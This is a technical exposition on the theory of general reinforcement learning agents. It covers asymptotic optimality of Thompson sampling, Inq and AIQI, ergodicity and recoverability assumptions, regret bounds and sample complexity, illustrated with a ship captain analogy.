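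The method works in general because the weight of the true environment does not go to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and gathering evidence about the optimal policy. If the agent draws an environment that wrongly predicts a better outcome, it tests the prediction by acting on it. Unlike BayesExp, the method explores only policies that would be optimal in some environment the agent considers possible, so in some classes the agent never learns what other policies would do.

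Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class that contains the true environment. Because the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value lies between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to the probability of a gap above ε going to zero for every ε > 0. The theorem does not restrict how fast the effective horizon grows, so it also covers the discount 1/(k(k+1)).

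They also prove that Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In their example, one action always earns 0.5. Taking the other action twice never leads to a better reward, but the agent considers it possible that it will from some later step k onwards. No finite history rules out all such values of k, so the agent keeps drawing environments in which trying is the best policy. Once it takes the first action of an attempt, it is committed to the second. With γ = 0.9, its value therefore falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 infinitely often.

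Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2019 and 2020 papers both cite the 2016 paper for the claim that Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. But the 2016 paper explicitly leaves that question open, and a later summary of the work by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues again claims only convergence in mean. Convergence in mean implies that the gap is small with high probability at any given late step, but it doesn't by itself rule out the behaviour of the fourth policy in the table, which keeps returning to the worse arm for half of its life so far.

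Thompson sampling can also lose much more reward than a Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose one arm is known to give a reward of 0.99, and exactly one of 1,000 other arms gives 1 while the rest give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent with a moderate discount pulls the known arm and loses 10 units of reward over 1,000 steps. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one and loses about 500 units.

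A different prior can reduce such losses. If the class contains the mixture ξ itself, as Solomonoff's class of semimeasures does, the designer can give ξ a prior weight of 0.99. Evidence never changes this weight, so the agent follows AIXI's plan in 99% of its draws and remains asymptotically optimal in mean.

### Inq and the conflict with the 2011 theorem

In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter presented the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq), an agent that satisfies the strong version of asymptotic optimality, although Lattimore and Hutter state in their abstract that no agent can satisfy it.

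Like BayesExp, Inq looks for the most informative plans, which the paper calls expeditions. At every step it considers expeditions of every length m, including those that it could have started up to m − 1 steps ago and might now continue. It takes the next action of each expedition with probability

min(1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain of the expedition),

where η is a constant. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest value in ξ. The first term in the brackets ensures that the probabilities never add up to more than one.

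Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue an expedition. For a three-step expedition, the probability of taking each step is at most 1/36, so the chance that Inq completes it this way is at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues explain that an agent locked into long expeditions would suffer a sharp drop in value infinitely often. By deciding afresh, Inq behaves like the second policy in the table instead of the third.

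Because the entropy is finite, Inq can expect to gain only a finite amount of information in total. If some expedition's expected gain stayed above a fixed level infinitely often, Inq would keep having at least a fixed chance of completing it, and its expected total gain would be infinite. So the expected gains all go to zero, and the exploration probability goes to zero with them. With a 1/t schedule, by contrast, exploration declines even if there is still plenty to learn.

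By the theorem, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including stochastic ones. The theorem requires a prior with finite entropy and a bounded effective horizon, which geometric discounting gives.

The apparent conflict is explained by a difference in policies, since the 2011 proof covers only deterministic policies and Inq randomizes. The discount doesn't explain it, because the 2011 theorem covers geometric discounting too. The class of environments doesn't explain it either, because Lattimore and Hutter consider only deterministic environments, and Inq's class contains all of these and more, which makes its task harder.

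The locked channel shows where the proof relies on this. A deterministic captain who is about to sail south for three days has a gap of at least 0.13 at the start of the run, so to be strongly optimal he must stop making such runs after some day T, and the lock can then take effect. A captain who decides afresh on each day t, sailing south with probability t^(−1/3), makes infinitely many three-day runs, so no such T exists. In the plain environment, his gap before each decision is still only about half the chance of sailing south, or about 0.005 on day one million. Lattimore and Hutter concluded that strong asymptotic optimality essentially requires exploration to stop, but for a randomized policy only the probability of exploring has to go to zero.

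### Agents that predict their own rewards

All these agents use a model of the environment to predict the results of different plans. *A Model-Free Universal AI* presents AIQI, an agent without such a model. For each available action, AIQI directly predicts the return, which is the discounted reward it will receive if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. Its hypotheses are rules for predicting returns, and it combines them in a Bayesian mixture. With a fixed probability τ, AIQI chooses an action at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest predicted return.

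Because τ never falls, any finite sequence of actions keeps some minimum probability, so AIQI eventually opens a lock like the captain's. But it also keeps making random mistakes forever. AIQI is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal only up to a tolerance ε, meaning that with probability one its gap eventually stays below any level above ε. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires random actions in at most one step out of 1,000. AIQI must also predict returns over at least 66 steps, in units of at most a thousandth.

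In the proof, the predictions converge along the agent's own path, and constant exploration makes them accurate for short deviations from that path too. AIQI then nearly always chooses the best next action, given how it will behave afterwards. If this holds throughout the effective horizon, its whole policy is nearly optimal.

The crucial assumption is a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture contains the rule that correctly predicts the returns AIQI obtains in the true environment. Those returns depend on AIQI's own actions, which in turn depend on the mixture, so a mixture of all computable rules may not contain the right one. Giving both AIQI and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle can satisfy the assumption. Inq needs only the true environment to be in its class.

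AIQI also depends on having chosen the actions in its history itself. If another policy chose them, AIQI learns which returns followed under that policy, and these may predict its own returns poorly. The paper proves that AIQI can then fail to become even approximately optimal in classes where some policy would succeed, whereas AIXI succeeds wherever any policy can.

The same proof method applies to Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI learns one model of the environment and another of its own behaviour. It chooses the action with the highest predicted value, assuming it will keep behaving as its self-model predicts. The 2023 paper claimed that Self-AIXI is asymptotically optimal, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* reports that the proof relied on unjustified assumptions. It instead adds random actions to Self-AIXI at a fixed rate and proves optimality up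 to a tolerance that depends on that rate. The new theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the true environment belongs to the class of environments Self-AIXI considers and its own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. The theorem does not cover the original Self-AIXI, which has no added exploration.

### No rate of convergence

None of these theorems bounds how long the gap takes to become small. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

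No single number of steps could work for a whole class of this kind. An agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly will, like any forecaster, get half of n arbitrary bits wrong on average, and n can be as large as we like. The forecaster's total error still has a bound in terms of K(μ), but the theorems about agents give no such bound.

The proofs suggest very long waits. If Lattimore and Hutter's agent has two actions and γ = 0.9, and loses 0.1 in value on average by following its current model, the proof relies on a random burst that matches the optimal policy for 37 steps in a row. Each burst has about a 1 in 137 billion chance of doing so, and the agent starts only about 14 bursts in its first million steps. For AIQI with two actions and ε = 0.1, the proof applies only once the error in its forecasts is below about 10^(−129). These figures come from worst-case arguments, and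 the agents may learn much faster in ordinary environments, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

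## Assuming that mistakes can be undone

An agent may eventually act as well as possible from its present position and still earn little reward, because an early mistake left it in a bad position that it cannot escape. Guaranteeing a high total reward, counted from the start, therefore requires assuming that the agent can recover from its early mistakes. Several assumptions of this kind are called ergodicity or are used in its place. They differ in what the agent must be able to get back to and how quickly.

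### From revisiting states to regaining rewards

Under the strongest version of the assumption, the agent gets from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps, whatever policy it follows. Leike calls such an MDP ergodic. Suppose gales blow so hard that, whatever course the captain sets, he has a probability of at least 0.1 of ending the day in any given one of three ports. He then reaches any given port within ten days on average, even if he is trying to avoid it. Few environments meet this condition. It fails if the captain can choose to stay in port, because he could then follow a policy of never leaving.

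Hutter requires only that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. Ports joined by two-way routes meet this condition, even if the captain can choose to stay in one port. In a finite MDP, the condition means that every state can be reached from every other. Leike calls this property "weakly communicating", while MDP textbooks usually call it "communicating". A theorem about "ergodic MDPs" may therefore assume either of two quite different conditions.

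A reef violates Hutter's condition because the ship can't leave it under any policy, but some harmless environments violate it too. Suppose the ship starts in the yard where it was built and can never return. No policy can make it visit the yard infinitely often, so the condition fails, although the captain loses nothing by leaving.

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, require that the agent can regain its rewards, whether or not it can revisit states. They compare an agent that takes k actions, possibly bad ones, and then learns what the true environment is with an agent that acts optimally from the beginning. The environment is value-stable if the first agent can keep up with the second after those k actions, apart from a loss that is small compared with k.

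To state this exactly, let R*(k, n) be the second person's reward over the n steps that follow step k, and R(k, n) the first person's. For every ε > 0 and every history of k steps, the first person must have a policy for which

P(R*(k, n) − R(k, n) > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε).

Here d(k, ε)/k must go to zero as k grows, and φ(1, ε) + φ(2, ε) + … must be finite. The term d accounts for reward lost to past mistakes, while nε and φ allow for bad luck. The same d and φ must apply to every history of length k, however badly the agent acted. The definition also requires that the best long-run average reward exists.

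Every finite MDP that is ergodic in Hutter's sense is value-stable, and so is the world with the shipyard. The forecaster's problems are also value-stable, because a wrong forecast today does not prevent a correct one tomorrow. Ryabko and Hutter prove value-stability for POMDPs under the extra condition that any reward that ever occurs is possible in every state and after every action.

They also give an example with infinitely many states. Slot machines stand in a row, numbered from 0, and the agent can play the current machine, move up by one, or jump back to machine 0. This environment is value-stable whatever the machines pay. It is not value-stable if the jump is replaced with a move down by one, and machine 0 always pays 1 while the others pay nothing. An agent that has moved up k times then needs k steps to return, so its loss is as large as k.

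The environment is still "recoverable" in Ryabko and Hutter's weaker sense, which requires that after any finite history, some policy can attain the best possible upper average. The upper average is the highest level to which the average reward keeps returning. For any countable class of recoverable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a policy whose average reward comes as close as desired to the best such level infinitely often, though it may fall well below that level in between. An environment with a reef is not even recoverable, because no policy can attain the best upper average after the agent hits the reef.

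Leike and colleagues use the word "recoverable" for something else. Let h be the history before step t. An environment μ is recoverable in their sense if

sup(π) | E[V(π*, μ, h) if π* produced h] − E[V(π*, μ, h) if π produced h] | → 0 as t → ∞,

where the supremum runs over all policies π. A captain who sails as badly as possible until day t and then switches to the optimal policy must have nearly the same prospects as one who followed it all along.

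Prospects here mean discounted value, so whether an environment is recoverable can depend on the discount. Suppose one port earns 1 a day, the other earns 0, and a captain in the wrong port needs one day to change over. His value falls short of the best possible by today's share of the remaining discount weight, γₜ/Γₜ. With a geometric discount of γ = 0.9, this share is always 0.1, so the environment isn't recoverable. With the discount 1/t², the share is about 1/t, which goes to zero, so the environment is recoverable. Leike and colleagues note that every weakly communicating POMDP with finitely many states is recoverable if the effective horizon grows without limit. An ordinary slot-machine problem is recoverable under any discount, because past pulls do not affect later ones.

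In finite MDPs, ergodicity under every policy implies ergodicity under some policy, which implies value-stability, which implies recoverability in Ryabko and Hutter's sense. Recoverability as Leike and colleagues define it neither implies value-stability nor follows from it. Suppose a captain earns 1 a day in port, and if he leaves on day t, he needs t^0.7 days to return. This environment is value-stable because t^0.7 is small compared with t. But if his effective horizon grows only like √t, he loses nearly all his discounted reward before he gets back, so the environment is not recoverable under that discount. Conversely, suppose rewards ignore the agent's actions and alternate between 0 and 1 in blocks that keep doubling in length. Every policy then has the same expected future reward, so the environment is recoverable, but the average reward never converges, so it is not value-stable.

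### Restarting in episodes

Experimenters often make an environment recoverable by ending each episode after at most L steps and returning the agent to the start. What happens in one episode doesn't affect the environment in the next, so past mistakes can reduce future reward by at most L, no matter how long the agent has been running. The environment is therefore value-stable with d = L. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a mistake on the first step loses at most 1,000 units of reward, or 0.1% of the most the agent could receive in a million steps.

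A guarantee that assumes restarts does not apply where nobody resets the world. The restart also has to restore everything that affects later rewards. For example, giving a captain a new ship after every wreck is not enough if the old wrecks block the harbour.

### Why the Bayes-optimal agent inherits the guarantee

The theorem that Hutter proved in 2002, that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing for a class whenever any policy is, has a short proof.

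Fix a lifetime of m steps. Let L(π, ν) be the expected average reward per step that policy π loses in environment ν, compared with the policy that is optimal there. This loss is never negative and never more than 1. Suppose that for each m there is a policy π̃ whose loss goes to zero in every environment of the class as m grows. For the true environment μ and the Bayes-optimal policy π^ξ,

w(μ) · L(π^ξ, μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(π^ξ, ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · L(π̃, ν).

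The first inequality holds because no loss is negative, so a single term cannot exceed the whole sum. The second holds because π^ξ has the highest value in the mixture, and the highest weighted average value means the lowest weighted average loss. Dividing by w(μ) gives

L(π^ξ, μ) ≤ (1/w(μ)) · Σ w(ν) · L(π̃, ν).

The factor 1/w appears in this bound because the agent's whole permitted loss could fall in the true environment μ, with none in any other. The smaller the weight w on μ, the larger that loss can be. The prediction bound contains only the logarithm of 1/w. If μ has a weight of 1/1,000 and π̃ loses 0.00001 per step on average over the class, the bound on the agent's loss in μ is 0.01.

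It remains to show that the sum goes to zero. Each term does by assumption, but there may be infinitely many terms. For any ε > 0, finitely many environments have all but ε of the prior weight. The others together contribute at most ε, because no loss exceeds 1. Eventually the losses in the finitely many environments all stay below ε, and from then on the sum is at most 2ε.

The argument makes no assumption about states, memory or computability. The only difficulty is finding π̃, which can be arbitrarily crude because nobody has to run it. No suitable π̃ exists for HeavenHell, because any policy's losses in the two environments add up to one.

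Ryabko and Hutter find a suitable policy for every countable class of value-stable environments. Their policy acts on a current hypothesis about the environment. It occasionally tests a rival hypothesis, under which a higher average reward is achievable, by acting optimally for that rival. If the higher reward fails to appear, the policy rejects the rival. If it keeps appearing, the policy rejects the current hypothesis, under which it was impossible. The tests continue after the policy adopts the true hypothesis, but the reward lost in recovering from each one is small compared with the agent's age. Where the best average reward over m steps tends to the same limit as the best long-run average, Hutter's theorem implies that the Bayes-optimal policy also succeeds.

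The reward lost in recovering must be small compared with k. Ryabko and Hutter show this with a class of environments in which action a always earns 1. In ν₀, action b always earns 0. In νₛ, for s = 1, 2, …, action b earns 2, but only after the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has ever taken a. An agent that knows its environment can always recover while losing about k in reward. An agent that doesn't know its environment has to test b, and each test takes up half its steps so far. If it keeps testing, its average reward in ν₀ repeatedly falls to one half or less. If it stops, it misses the reward of 2 in some other environment.

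If we remove ν₀, the remaining class has a self-optimizing policy, although none of its environments is value-stable. The agent can keep testing, because one of its tests is sure to succeed. Value-stability is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and whether an agent can learn to do well in an environment depends on which other environments are in the class.

Value-stability may not be enough when the class of environments is uncountable. For example, the environments could be all infinite binary sequences, with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. Each of these environments is value-stable, but for any deterministic policy there is a sequence on which it gets every bit wrong.

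### Exploring an ergodic MDP

For MDPs that are ergodic in his sense, Hutter sketches a simple π̃. It takes uniformly random actions for the first k₀ of its m steps and counts how often each action leads from each state to each other state. It then follows the policy that would be optimal if these frequencies were the true probabilities.

Random actions are enough to explore such an environment. With S states, a path of at most S − 1 transitions leads from any state to any other. If there are A actions and every possible transition has probability at least p, a random agent completes a given path with probability at least (p/A)^(S−1). This bound may be tiny, but it is fixed, so the expected number of times the agent observes each possible transition grows in proportion to k₀. The error in an observed frequency shrinks like one over the square root of the number of observations, and the resulting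 policy's average reward falls short of the optimum by the same order, k₀^(−1/2).

The random phase causes an average loss of at most k₀/m per step over the agent's life. A longer phase increases this loss and reduces the loss from wrong estimates. The two losses are of the same order when k₀ is about m^(2/3), and then both are of order m^(−1/3).

Ignoring constants, an agent that lives for a million steps should explore for 10,000 of them and will lose about 0.01 per step. If it lives for a billion steps, it should explore for a million and will lose about 0.001 per step. Reducing the loss tenfold therefore takes a life a thousand times as long. The constants depend on p, A and S and can be enormous.

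In this argument, ergodicity ensures that random actions reach every state and that the agent can always return from wherever they take it. If there were a reef on the chart, 10,000 random courses would probably wreck the ship long before the captain had estimated anything.

By the self-optimizing theorem, the Bayes-optimal policy for any finite or countable class of ergodic MDPs approaches the optimal average reward. For a finite class, its loss is of order m^(−1/3). For an infinite class, the theorem gives no rate, because the constants of different MDPs may have no common bound, so their weighted sum may be infinite.

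The class of all ergodic MDPs is uncountable because transition probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1. Hutter suggests using only the MDPs with rational or computable probabilities, which can approximate any other ergodic MDP arbitrarily closely. He adds that most of his results extend to continuous families under mild conditions.

### Why the effective horizon must grow

The theorem so far uses a different policy for each lifetime. An agent that plans for a million steps may act differently from one that plans for ten million, even on the first step. Neither agent's average reward has a limit, because both agents stop. To get a single policy for an endless life, Hutter uses discounted value.

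The three-line argument still applies, but it now starts from the history h that the agent has reached, so it divides by the current weight w(μ | h) instead of the prior weight w(μ). The bound would be useless if the current weight could tend to zero. This weight equals w(μ) · μ(h)/ξ(h), and the martingale argument behind on-policy convergence shows that ξ(h)/μ(h) converges to a finite limit with probability one. The current weight of the true environment μ therefore stays above some positive number.

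The comparison policy π̃ now has to do well from step k onwards, for later and later k. For ergodic MDPs, Hutter lets it ignore everything that happened earlier, explore at random for Δ steps, and then exploit what it has learned. For this to be nearly optimal, those Δ steps must carry a negligible share of the remaining weight, even though Δ itself has to grow so that the estimates become accurate. Hutter's condition for this is

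γₖ₊₁/γₖ → 1.

If neighbouring steps have almost the same weight, any fixed number of steps is eventually negligible, and so is a number that grows slowly enough.

The discount 1/k² satisfies the condition. Its remaining weight at step k is about 1/k, so after a million steps an agent can explore for 1,000 more and use up only about 0.1% of what remains. Under a geometric discount, the ratio of remaining weight from one step to the next stays at γ. With γ = 0.99, 100 steps of exploration use up 63% of the remaining weight at any age, and 1,000 steps use up more than 99.99%, which leaves almost no weight on rewards the agent could earn from what it learned.

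This is compatible with the result for the agent Inq, whose value converges to the optimal value under geometric discounting in every computable environment. Taking Inq as π̃ in Hutter's theorem does not show that the Bayes-optimal agent does equally well, because the theorem applies only to histories on which π̃ succeeds. Inq succeeds on the histories it produces itself, because it keeps exploring. The Bayes-optimal agent may have stopped exploring early, and on the resulting history even Inq would need time to catch up. Hutter's π̃ therefore has to succeed after every possible history, which requires a growing horizon.

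The discounted theorem also compares values only from the position the agent has reached, so an agent can satisfy it even after a mistake that can't be undone. In an ergodic MDP, this makes no difference in the limit as the horizon grows, because the best achievable value becomes almost the same from every state.

### From eventual optimality to small regret

Asymptotic optimality has the same weakness, and recoverability repairs it. Leike and colleagues prove that the regret after m steps, divided by m, goes to zero if three conditions hold:

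- The agent's policy π is asymptotically optimal in mean in the true environment μ.
- μ is recoverable in their sense.
- The discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

The regret here is undiscounted and counted from the first step. It compares the agent with the policy that earns the most reward in μ over m steps.

Let π′ be any such rival. For late steps t, the proof compares four expected values, where "on π′" means that π′ produced the history before step t:

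value of π′ on π′ ≤ value of π* on π′ ≈ value of π* on π ≈ value of π on π.

The inequality holds because π* is optimal in μ. The first approximation follows from recoverability, since the highest achievable expected future reward is almost the same whichever policy acted before. The second follows from asymptotic optimality. Therefore, from some step t₀ on, the rival's expected discounted reward exceeds the agent's by less than ε.

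A lemma then turns discounted rewards into plain sums. If H is the effective horizon at step m for tolerance ε, the regret after m steps is at most

t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

Suppose m is a million, t₀ is 10,000 and ε is 0.01. With a geometric discount of 0.99, the horizon is 459 steps and the bound is about 20,400, or 0.02 per step. With the discount 1/t², the horizon is about 99 million steps, and the bound exceeds the total reward the agent could earn. An agent whose horizon grows in proportion to its age may repeatedly spend a fixed share of that horizon exploring, which would keep its average regret from falling to zero. The theorem gives no rate because it doesn't bound t₀.

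The two theorems thus make different demands on the discount. Hutter's needs a horizon that grows, and the regret theorem needs one that doesn't grow too fast. Leike lists a discount that meets both conditions:

| Discount | Horizon at step 10,000 (ε = 0.01) | Horizon at step 1,000,000 | Hutter's discounted theorem for ergodic MDPs | Regret theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | 459 | 459 | does not apply | applies, but few MDPs are recoverable |
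| e^(−√t)/√t | about 940 | about 9,200 | applies | applies |
| 1/t² | about 990,000 | about 99 million | applies | does not apply |

Geometric discounting can make regret grow linearly even in an environment without traps. Suppose the captain's home port earns 0.5 a day, a distant port earns 1 a day, and the voyage takes ten days without reward in either direction. This MDP has no traps. With γ = 0.9, going is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while staying is worth 0.5. Even a captain who knows all this stays at home forever. He acts optimally under his own discount, but his regret grows by half a unit a day and his total reward is only about half of what he could have had. Under a discount with a growing horizon, the higher reward at the distant port eventually outweighs the ten days without reward, and he sets sail.

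A policy can have small regret without being asymptotically optimal in mean. If a slot machine has two arms that pay 1 and 0, as in the example that Leike and colleagues give, a policy that pulls the worse arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a regret of only 20 after a million steps. But under a geometric discount, this policy is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class that contains the true environment, so its average regret goes to zero whenever that environment is recoverable and the discount meets the conditions. The theorem also covers Inq, but Inq's own guarantee holds only for a bounded horizon, which makes recoverability a much stronger requirement that bandits still meet but the two ports do not.

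### Restricting the class or restricting the world

The results for both kinds of agent guarantee good long-run performance if mistakes can be undone, but they require this of different environments. Hutter's theorem needs a class that admits self-optimizing policies, which is a condition on all the environments the agent considers possible. The regret theorem for Thompson sampling needs only the true environment to be recoverable, so the class can contain any number of other environments with traps.

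The captain with the dogmatic prior does badly even when his mistakes can be undone. If he can change channels every morning, his world is a two-armed bandit, an ergodic MDP in which no mistake lasts longer than a day. But he gives this world a weight of only 0.091, against 0.909 for the punishing environment, so he stays in the northern channel, which earns 0.5 a day, and never tries the southern one, which earns 1. After a million days his regret is 500,000.

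Hutter's inequality still holds for this captain, but it no longer helps, because no policy π̃ makes the loss vanish in both environments. Always sailing north loses nothing in the punishing environment and 0.5 in the true one, so its weighted loss is 0.091 · 0.5. Dividing by w(μ) = 0.091 gives a bound of 0.5, which is exactly what the captain loses. A policy that tries the southern channel on the first day would lose almost nothing in the true environment but 0.5 in the punishing one. Its weighted loss is about 0.45, and dividing by 0.091 gives a bound of 5, which is too large to rule anything out.

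If the designer removes the punishing environment, the prior can only delay learning. Suppose the captain now gives a weight of 0.999 to the southern channel earning nothing and 0.001 to it earning 1. If he tries that channel on the first day, he loses 0.5 if it fails and gains 0.5 a day for the rest of his life if it succeeds. He therefore tries it if he plans for more than about 1,000 days.

With Thompson sampling, the punishing environment can stay in the class, because the captain eventually draws the safe one. At γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, he follows each draw for 44 days. He makes ten draws on average before the safe one, losing about 220 units of reward in total, and loses nothing after that.

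A designer needs different evidence for each assumption. To rely on Hutter's theorem, she must give the agent a prior that assigns zero probability to every environment that would make the class fail the theorem's condition, which in practice means excluding traps. If the world does contain a trap, the true environment lies outside the class, so neither the theorem nor the guarantee of accurate forecasts along the agent's own path applies. The agent also has no hypothesis under which caution would be worthwhile. The regret theorem for Thompson sampling lets her leave the agent's hypotheses as broad as she likes, but she must know that the actual environment is recoverable.

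A designer can sometimes know that mistakes can be undone because she built the environment, for example with restarts. A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't benefit from that knowledge unless she puts it into the prior. If the agent's class still contains environments in which the restart fails after some untried action, the agent may avoid that action forever, even though the restart would have worked every time.

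## Counting the steps a guarantee costs

An agent in an ergodic environment can recover from every mistake, but it may have to make an enormous number of mistakes before it does well. The limit theorems do not bound that number. In some harmless environments, no agent can keep it small enough to fit into a lifetime.

### A lock that resets after every mistake

A lock on the captain's chest works like Hutter's example in which only one of N actions ever gives a reward. At each step the captain enters a complete 20-bit code. The right code gives a reward of 1, every other code gives 0, and the lock then resets. All 2^20 possible environments, one for each code, are ergodic even in the strongest sense, because the lock is in the same state before every try.

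If all codes are equally likely, the captain needs about 524,000 tries on average, whereas the forecaster with 2^20 candidate sequences makes at most 20 errors. Both start out missing 20 bits of information. Each of the forecaster's errors gives her at least one bit, but the captain's first failed try gives him about 1.4 millionths of a bit.

The self-optimizing theorem applies to the lock, so the Bayes-optimal agent's average reward approaches 1 as its lifetime grows. An agent with 100 million tries loses about 0.5% of the best possible reward, but one with 100,000 tries has less than a 10% chance of opening the lock, and its expected average reward is about 0.05.

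Lengthening the code from 20 bits to 40 raises the limit on the forecaster's errors from 20 to 40. At one try a second, the captain could go through all the 20-bit codes in 12 days, but he would need about 35,000 years for the 40-bit ones. Such a lock is an ordinary environment by the standards of the universal prior. Spelling out the code adds only about 40 bits to the lock's description, so the whole environment may be far simpler than a weather process of 1,000 bits.

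### The price for N arbitrary environments

Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the cost grows with the size of the class. Their agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL), knows that the true environment is one of N candidates, which may depend on the whole history in any way. They count the steps at which MERL's value is more than ε below the best achievable value from the current history. With probability at least 1 − δ, whichever candidate is true, this number is at most of order

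N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log²(N/(δε(1 − γ))),

where γ is the geometric discount factor. As a function of N alone, the bound grows like N log² N, whereas the forecaster's limit grows like log N.

MERL keeps a list of the candidates that are still plausible. At each step, it considers the policies that are optimal in some candidate and finds the one whose predicted value differs most between two candidates on the list. If the difference is above ε/4, MERL follows that policy for about one effective horizon and compares the reward it receives with both predictions. Otherwise, the plausible candidates predict nearly the same value for each of these policies, so MERL takes the action that is optimal in the first candidate on its list, which will be close to optimal in the true environment too.

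An agent for small MDPs can reject a candidate by comparing its transition probabilities with the observed frequencies. MERL can't do this because no history recurs. Instead it adds up how far the rewards fell below the higher prediction or rose above the lower one, and removes a candidate when the total is too large to be due to chance. For the true environment the expected total is zero, so MERL is unlikely to remove it.

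Most of the bound follows from this procedure. MERL has to detect an error of order ε(1 − γ), as a share of the largest possible value, and doing so in noisy rewards takes about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) tests. Each test lasts about 1/(1 − γ) steps, up to a logarithmic factor. Each test examines only two candidates, so the total number of steps is proportional to N.

Halving ε quadruples the bound. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 with ε fixed multiplies the bound by about 1,000, because Lattimore and colleagues measure value as the plain discounted sum of rewards, which can be as large as 1/(1 − γ). If ε is instead a fixed share of that maximum, the same change in γ multiplies the bound by only about 10.

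For 2^20 environments, N ln² N is about 200 million, and the constants in the proof make the bound much larger. With γ = 0.9, 95% confidence and an accuracy of one tenth of the largest possible value, the explicit bound is more than 10^18 steps.

No agent can avoid the factor N in general. Lattimore and colleagues describe N MDPs with the same four states and N actions. In one state, a single action is slightly better than the others, and that action is different in each MDP. The agent in effect faces a slot machine with N arms, so by known results for slot machines it needs at least order N/(ε²(1 − γ)³) · log(1/δ) steps. This matches MERL's bound except for logarithmic factors.

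For infinite classes, the distance between two environments is defined as the largest difference in value over all histories and policies. If N balls of radius ε cover the class, a modified MERL satisfies the same bound with accuracy 2ε. A compact class has such a finite cover for every ε.

The number of balls can greatly overstate the difficulty. Suppose each channel gives a fixed unknown reward between 0 and 1, and the largest possible value is 1. With balls of radius 0.05, covering the possibilities takes 10 balls for one channel and 10^10 for ten, but testing ten channels takes only about ten times as long as testing one. For the same reason, MERL's bound for MDPs grows exponentially with the number of states, while the steps needed by the best algorithms grow at most quadratically.

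The class of all computable environments is not compact, and no agent has a finite bound for it. In the earlier example, one action starts giving reward at an unknown step i, or never, while another always gives 0.5. If two values of i are far apart, the two environments are nearly at the maximum distance, because just after the earlier step the action is worth nearly 1 in one environment and nearly 0 in the other. There are infinitely many such environments, so no finite number of small balls covers them. An agent that tests the action at regular intervals keeps making small mistakes forever if the action never gives reward. If the agent tests more and more rarely, it may take arbitrarily long to notice that the action has started giving reward.

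MERL needs no ergodicity assumption because its bound, like asymptotic optimality, does not penalize an agent for the rewards it loses after falling into a trap. By this count, a captain who wrecks his ship on the first day makes only one bad decision, and so scores far better than someone who opens the lock after half a million failures and then earns 1 a day. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes the agent with the lowest count would head straight for a trap, and they call this a failure of the criterion.

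### What the factor 1/w costs

A theorem about ergodic MDPs excludes the reef, but its guarantee can take just as many steps. If the true environment μ takes 100 bits to describe and w(μ) is 2^(−100), the bound on the forecaster's total error, ln(1/w(μ)), is about 69. The factor 1/w(μ) in the self-optimizing theorem is 2^100, or about 10^30.

In a finite class of ergodic MDPs, Hutter's randomly exploring policy loses at most a constant times m^(−1/3) per step over m steps. If the constant is 1, m^(−1/3) has to be at most 0.01 · 2^(−100) to guarantee that the Bayes-optimal agent loses at most 0.01 per step in the 100-bit environment. This takes about 2 · 10^96 steps.

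Part of this number comes from a loose bound in the proof. In the lock with N equally likely codes, a policy that tries the codes in order fails about N/2 times on average over the class. With w = 1/N, Hutter's inequality therefore gives the Bayes-optimal agent a bound of about N²/2 failures, although it never fails more than N − 1 times. But even the best agent fails about N/2 times on average, so a loss proportional to 1/w is unavoidable here. With a 100-bit code, that average is about 6 · 10^29 failures.

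A constant of 1 is also optimistic, because random exploration can take a very long time to reach some states. With S states, A actions and a smallest nonzero transition probability of p, the guaranteed chance of reaching a given state within S − 1 steps is (p/A)^(S−1). For 30 states, 4 actions and p = 0.1, this is about 3 in 10^47.

Some environments are as hard for a random agent as this formula implies. Suppose the captain enters his 20-bit code one bit at a time, and a wrong bit resets the lock to the start. The lock has 21 states, including the open one, and the captain has two actions. All transitions are certain, so p is 1 and the formula gives 2^(−20). A captain who enters random bits needs about 2.1 million steps on average to open the lock.

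### When the agent can see its progress

Now suppose the lock displays how many bits the captain has entered correctly. Whenever he enters a wrong bit, he sees the lock reset and knows that the other bit is right. He then re-enters the bits he knows and continues. He makes at most 20 mistakes, like the forecaster, and opens the lock within 230 steps. A 40-bit lock takes at most 860 steps, or about 14 minutes at one bit a second.

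The visible lock still has 2^40 possible codes, but the captain chooses between two bits at only 40 positions, which makes 80 state–action pairs, and he can learn about each pair separately. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) considers an agent that can sample the result of any action in any state. It proves that order P log(P/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples are enough to estimate the value of every action to within ε, where P is the number of state–action pairs. It also proves a lower bound of the same order. The formula closely resembles MERL's bound, but for the 40-bit lock P is 80, whereas N is about a trillion.

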